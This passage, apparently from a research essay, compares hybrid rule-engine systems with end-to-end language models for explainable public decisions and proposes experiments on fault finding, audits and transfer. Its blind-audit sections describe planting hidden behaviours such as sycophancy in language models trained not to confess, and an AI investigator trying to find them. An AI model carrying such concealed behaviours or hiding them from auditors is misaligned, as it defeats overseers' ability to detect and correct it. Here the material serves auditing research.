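| Agents designed automatically | – | – | 65.0% | 81.7% |

Only two of the 14 structured results beat the baseline, both with GPT-4o mini, and the larger gain was five questions. Han and colleagues conclude that structure helps stronger models and hurts weaker ones. That may be right, but all four models they tested are far behind current ones. The models Du tested applied a named rule without error, so today's models would probably follow the steps much more reliably, and might also need them less.

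Criteria closer to those of human annotators did not always come with more accurate answers. Another language model judged which method's criteria were closest to the annotators'. For GPT-4o mini, it chose the three-prompt version in 40 of 75 cases and the one-prompt version in 13, although the one-prompt version was more accurate. An auditor who preferred the more human-looking trace would have picked the less accurate system. People also found the method hard. The annotators were law students working in pairs, and Han and colleagues discarded 12 of their 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent.

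A language model carried out every step in that study, including the sums. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that answers questions about Denmark's old rules for close contacts of people infected with Covid-19. Its language model handles only the conversation, while an explicit rule engine works out what the rules require. The paper compares this design with a purely rule-based version and a version that relies on a language model alone.

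They are also encoding a 21-page guideline on grants for students with disabilities. According to page 14, if the agency asks for more information and the student neither replies nor requests an extension, the agency decides using the information it has, which often means a refusal. The engine represents each step as an activity with conditions and obligations. Once a caseworker asks for information, the agency must set a deadline, and the deadline can't expire before its date. At any stage, the engine can list what the student may do and what the agency must do.

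Chalkidis and colleagues rest much of their case on accountability. They argue that a municipality can't reasonably answer for a chatbot's advice if nobody can show the legal reasoning behind it. This argument would hold even if a plain language model gave equally accurate advice. But the engine reasons from facts that the language model extracts. If the model takes "I stayed at my sister's" to mean that the two live together, the engine will apply the wrong rule, even though it reasons correctly from the facts it was given.

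Turning legislation into formal rules takes a lot of manual work, and older rule-based systems often failed when users were vague or a case fell outside the rules. Covid guidance changed often during the pandemic, and a rule engine would have needed a new version each time.

### Language models that write their own structure

Language models can now do some of that manual work, which blurs the contrast between the two kinds of system. Chalkidis and colleagues describe legal AI systems in which a language model translates a tax question into a query for a logic program, which then derives the answer. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025), language models fill in established decision schemes. For example, in a strategic conflict, the model proposes each side's options and estimates the payoffs, and ordinary code then finds the outcomes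 in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

Jansen and Pehlke call the boundary between the two layers an "explainability barrier" and want to move as much of the decision as possible to the readable side. The code calculates an exact answer from the payoffs it receives, but those payoffs are still the language model's guesses, so the code may correctly analyze the wrong conflict. The calculation is easy to move to the readable side, but the payoff estimates are harder to move and are usually what people want to dispute.

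A council could also give all its records to a current language model and ask it to choose a clinic site. The model might write a short program that adds nine estimated benefits, run it, and report site A. If that program determines the choice, the council has a trace, and anyone can change a number or replace the sum with a minimum. But the model might ignore the program's result, as ATHENA's language model can depart from its formula. The council can check by altering a value in the program and seeing whether the recommendation still matches the program's result.

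The model might also write a different program next time. That would hardly matter for a single clinic, but an aid agency that assesses households every month could add up the scores in March and protect the worst-off in April without anyone deciding to change the rule. The agency can prevent this by approving one program and using it for every household. It would then be running a hybrid system in which a language model drafts the rule and someone at the agency still has to read it.

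## Experiments that would test the claimed advantages

Hardly any of the evidence so far comes from studies that give a hybrid and an end-to-end system the same task and measure how well people can explain, transfer or audit each one, though researchers could run that comparison. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that claims about a model's inner workings help with debugging only if some result could refute them. The same standard applies here, so for each of the four tests below, researchers need to specify in advance a result that would count against the claimed advantage of structure.

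### A matched comparison

Published comparisons are poorly matched. In their survey, Delvecchio and colleagues list seven hybrids, each next to a purely neural competitor. The hybrids did worse in five cases and better in two, and one of those two comparisons used different measures for the two systems. They also complain that researchers often test a new hybrid on artificial tasks tailored to its features.

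In a fair test, two equally skilled teams, one hybrid and one end-to-end, would each build a system for a clinic from the same records, with the same computing budget and staff time. If the hybrid team paid people to label concepts, the end-to-end team would get the labels too. The end-to-end team could build on a current language model and use any explanation tool, including those that change inputs to see how the output changes and those that translate the model's activations into words. Reviewers of both systems would get the same AI assistant, since a real auditor would probably use one.

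Adding a third arm in which reviewers work on the hybrid with its trace hidden would take little extra work. If they do as well as reviewers who see the trace, the trace isn't responsible for any advantage the hybrid has.

The experimenters have to know the right answers. For the first two tests, they can simulate towns and set the true benefit of every site. The other two tests need real residents and populations.

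### Test 1: planted faults

The first test measures how often and how quickly reviewers find and repair faults that the experimenters have planted. Because a system without components has no "faulty component" to find, the experimenters should plant the same underlying mistake in both systems and describe it in ordinary terms, such as "journey times from neighbourhood 1 are too short" or "the system ignores neighbourhood 3". Some systems should contain two errors that cancel each other out, or leave out a group of residents altogether, because those faults are hard to see in a trace.

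Reviewers in both arms choose from the same list of ten causes. Each cause should be the right answer equally often, so that guessing scores 10%. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which collects records of AI agents doing scientific work, always naming the first step would have been right for 68.1% of the 116 runs with an error.

Some of the systems given to auditors should have no fault, because an auditor who always reports a fault will find every real one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor examined an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk. The auditor correctly reported no quirk in only 8% of trials when a prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, and in 49% and 53% of trials under two other prompts.

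After naming a cause, the reviewer repairs it, and the experimenters run the system on new cases. Verghese and colleagues define a measure for concept corrections that would work for both arms:

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_∅ is the average error before any repair and R_S is the average error after the reviewer has made the set of corrections S. A positive η means the repair did harm. Both arms should have the same limit on corrections, as in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark that holds this limit fixed across designs of concept bottleneck model.

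The result would count against structure if reviewers of the end-to-end system found and fixed about as many faults as reviewers of the hybrid in the same time, with no more false alarms. It would be a narrower failure if the hybrid helped only with faults in its written rule, which might also happen.

### How many reviews the first test needs

Suppose reviewers locate 80% of faults in the hybrid and 60% in the end-to-end system. The experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. With p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.6 and their average p̄ = 0.7, the number of reviews per arm is

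n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²
= (1.270 + 0.531)² / 0.04 ≈ 81.1,

which rounds up to 82.

That number of reviews is enough only if the reviews are independent. A person who finds one fault easily will probably find the next one too, so ten reviews by one person provide less information than ten reviews by ten people. If each person does m reviews and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the experiment needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many reviews as it would if they were all independent. With ten reviews each and a correlation of 0.2, that is 2.8 times as many, or 230 reviews per arm by 23 people.

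Reviews of the same fault aren't independent either. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in language models. An AI investigator then looked for them, with and without summaries of conversations that another auditing program had collected.

| Planted behaviour | Found without summaries | Found with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that might lead to harm to animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
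| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

Planting only the first behaviour would have made the summaries look very harmful, and planting only the second would have made them look very helpful, no matter how many runs the experiment included.

The clinic experiment therefore needs many different faults. If the hybrid's advantage averages 20 points but varies between faults with a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment needs about ten faults for 80% power, even with unlimited reviewers. A mixed-effects regression can account for differences between people and between faults. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used one to analyse 6,959 answers from 705 people. For the clinic, the regression should also let the hybrid's advantage vary between faults.

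A test with 82 reviews per arm could miss a useful advantage. If reviewers locate 70% of faults in both arms, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −14 to +14 points. Narrowing it to ±10 points takes about 162 independent reviews per arm. A study meant to show that structure makes no practical difference would need the larger sample.

### Trials that come close to the first test

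The closest existing trial is probably by Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. In a dataset of adults' incomes, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38. They trained models on data with and without this error, then showed 80 people plots covering 1,000 cases at a time and asked whether the error was present. Each person practised on 15 examples with feedback, then answered 15 more without it. One group's plots showed each input's contribution in a readable model like Amsterdam's Smart Check.

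| What people saw | Correct answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Contributions in a readable model | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| SHAP scores | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| LIME scores | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| Predictions only | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The readable model helped, but SHAP, which works on any model, helped about as much. This is fairly weak evidence against premise 7, the claim that end-to-end systems can't offer the same by other means. With only 20 people per group, the trial could have missed a sizeable difference. People also only had to say whether one known kind of error was present, not locate it among several components or repair it.

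The researchers also trained software to answer the same questions from the same information. It was right every time with either the readable model or SHAP, so the plots contained the evidence, but many people failed to use it. Running such software before the clinic experiment would show whether each arm's material contains enough information to find the faults.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers, some of which had planted defects such as wrong training labels or reliance on the background. The testers saw each model's predictions and heat maps of the image areas it had used. They rejected the model with wrong labels mainly because of its predictions. Most noticed that the heat maps for the model that relied on the background highlighted the wrong area, but they were still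 unsure whether to reject that model. The study did not include a hybrid, and the testers rated whole models instead of repairing them.

More recent work suggests that dividing an explanation into parts doesn't necessarily help people find errors in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people solutions to arithmetic, factual and logical questions in six formats, some with one planted error. People preferred solutions that began with a plan or split the question into subproblems, but they detected and located errors better in plain step-by-step text. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms. However, GPT-5 wrote every version, so the "parts" were sections of text rather than components that computed anything.

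Two studies are more favourable to structure. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people used an agent whose steps they could inspect and edit one by one. Some said they could "pinpoint" where it had gone wrong, but this is their impression rather than a measured success rate. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) measured how well 45 people who watched a simulated robot fail could identify the problem and its solution. Explanations improved both, though the effect was clearer for the problem than for the solution. The study compared having an explanation with having none, so it does not show which kind of system is easier to repair.

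### Blind audits

In a blind audit, the auditors don't know what the fault is or whether there is one. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams in an earlier exercise found the objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Such exercises are hard to repeat because auditors who know the answer can't take part again.

*AuditBench* gets around this by using an AI investigator, which starts afresh each time. The benchmark contains 56 versions of one Llama model, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them, and two ways of training the model not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each examination, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

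With only ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many text openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity did less well, and one intended to make the target more honest reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the target reported faults it didn't have. The end-to-end team in the clinic experiment should therefore pilot its tools first. A reviewer with every available tool might do worse than one with a few good ones, which would make the hybrid look better than it is.

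Haiku 4.5 is well behind current models, so the success rates are probably out of date. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. *AuditBench*'s main omission is hybrids, since all 56 targets are end-to-end language models. Researchers could add one by planting the same preference in two language models, one that makes the decision itself and one that only supplies scores to a written rule.

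### Test 2: check the names, then change the rule

The second test checks premise 2, that the names accurately describe what the components carry. Independent assessors label cases that the builders have never seen, including enough examples of every combination of concepts. The experimenters compare these labels with the system's concepts, then change the rule and score the new decisions.

Two controls show where any errors come from. The first applies the new rule directly to the assessors' labels, which gives the score the hybrid would get with perfect concepts. The second compares correcting some concept values under the right names with making the same number of changes under shuffled names. If the shuffled corrections help as much, the improvement doesn't depend on the names. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used a shuffled control of this kind to check its gains from corrections,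 such as a rise from 76.5% to 83.2% on bird photographs.

The end-to-end team also gets the new rule and the assessors' labels, and can retrain or reprompt its system. The hybrid fails the test if its concepts are often wrong or its decisions under the new rule are no better than those of the adapted end-to-end system.

Researchers can already test much of this with rsbench, a benchmark introduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024). Systems can solve its tasks using wrong concepts. The benchmark scores decisions and concepts separately with F1, which combines the share of reported cases that are correct with the share of true cases the system finds (1 is perfect). In one task, adding two handwritten digits, the hybrid DeepProbLog scored 0.94 on the sums and 0.06 on the digits.

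rsbench also measures concept collapse, the share of possible concept combinations that a system never reports. A housing network that reports everyone who qualifies as "disabled only" uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A network that swaps "disabled" and "homeless" uses all four and has a collapse of 0, so this measure can't replace fresh labels.

Another task uses computer-generated traffic scenes. Bortolotti and colleagues first tested the systems under normal traffic rules, then under rules that let the car cross red lights in an emergency.

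| System | Decisions, normal rules | Concepts | Decisions, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (hybrid) | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (hybrid) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP, a pretrained image model | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Both hybrids handled the change much better than the ordinary network, which fits the argument for structure. But the network with pretrained features did best under the new rules. The hybrids' low concept scores also mean their explanations were often wrong, even under the normal rules. The concept scores of the last two networks are less reliable because the researchers had to extract the concepts from the finished networks.

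Only the concept bottleneck model received concept labels, for about 700 scenes, so the systems did not have equal data. The experiment also did not include an end-to-end system whose builders had put the same effort into adapting it to the new rules. The tasks concern digits, shapes and traffic, so none of them requires weighing one person's interests against another's.

### Test 3: let affected people predict and object

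In the third test, residents receive decisions about their own area. One group gets the hybrid's trace. A second group gets the end-to-end system's best explanation and a tool for changing facts and rerunning the decision. A control group gets only the decision.

Residents first predict the system's choices in new cases, with partial credit for near misses, as Koujalgi and colleagues propose. Half of each group should also write down their own view of the sites beforehand, because doing so removed the harm caused by seeing the formula in one of the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

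In the next part, which matters more to residents, the experimenters put an error that changes the decision into the records for half of the cases. For example, they might record a 20-minute bus journey as 40 minutes. Residents may object to anything. An official who doesn't know which group the residents are in corrects any error the objection reveals and reruns the system. The main measure is the share of wrong decisions that residents get reversed. The experimenters also count objections to correct decisions, because a system that prompts everyone to object would overload officials.

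Experimenters should count objections to the rule separately, because officials cannot mark a claim like "you should protect the worst-off area" as right or wrong. For these objections, experimenters can check whether a resident correctly says what another rule would have chosen. The structured system fails this test if residents with the end-to-end tools predict these choices as well as residents with the structured system and get as many wrong decisions reversed.

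The experiments by Bogani and colleagues are the best controlled so far. Everyone who received AI support used the same concept bottleneck model, which was right on eight of ten cases. Some people saw only its answer, others also saw its concepts, and others could also change those concepts. Any difference between these groups therefore came from what people could see and do, not from the model's accuracy.

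In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time without support, 81% when they saw only the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, whether or not they could change them. The differences between the three supported groups were not significant. But when the model was wrong, people who saw concepts they could not change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

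In the second study, 342 people had to tell two kinds of sparrow apart. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that showing people concepts they can change can work better than showing only the AI's answer, but only if people find the task hard, can easily recognise the concepts and use the controls. The last condition is hard to interpret because people who use the controls may simply be more careful.

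These experiments did not compare the hybrid system with an end-to-end system that had its own explanation tools. The participants also had no personal stake in the decisions and no one to raise objections with.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), lay people working with accurate models made most of their changes to learn how the model responded, not to fix mistakes. The clinic experiment should therefore keep changes residents make to explore the system separate from their formal objections.

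### Test 4: move both systems

In the fourth test, the teams build both systems in each of several towns and try each system in all the other towns. The experimenters score decisions by the rule the receiving town has chosen, because otherwise a difference in values between towns would look like a prediction error.

Each system is tested in the new setting twice, first unchanged and then adapted using the same local records, say 200 of them. The hybrid team uses the records to replace one component, and the end-to-end team uses them for further training. As a control, the hybrid team also replaces a component that the move should not have affected. If that helps just as much, the benefit comes from having local data and not from replacing the right component.

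Suppose the average loss of benefit from wrong decisions, in points, turns out as follows.

| | Hybrid | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Trained fully in the new town | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Moved unchanged | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Moved and adapted with 200 records | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The hybrid's transfer loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2, and the end-to-end system's from 0.6 to 0.1. The new town would still lose less benefit with the end-to-end system, so this result would count against structure on accuracy, even though the hybrid gained more from the local records. To support the replacement claim, the hybrid would need a smaller transfer loss than the end-to-end system after adaptation, or the same loss with fewer local records, and in either case its total error could not be larger.

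The existing studies each cover part of this design. The lottery experiments moved whole models between samples, and Eckstein and colleagues replaced components without changing the population.

The number of towns limits this test more than the number of residents does. Six towns give 30 ordered pairs, but each town appears in ten of them, so one unusual town can distort a third of the results. The experimenters should calculate their uncertainty from the six towns and not treat the 30 pairs as independent.
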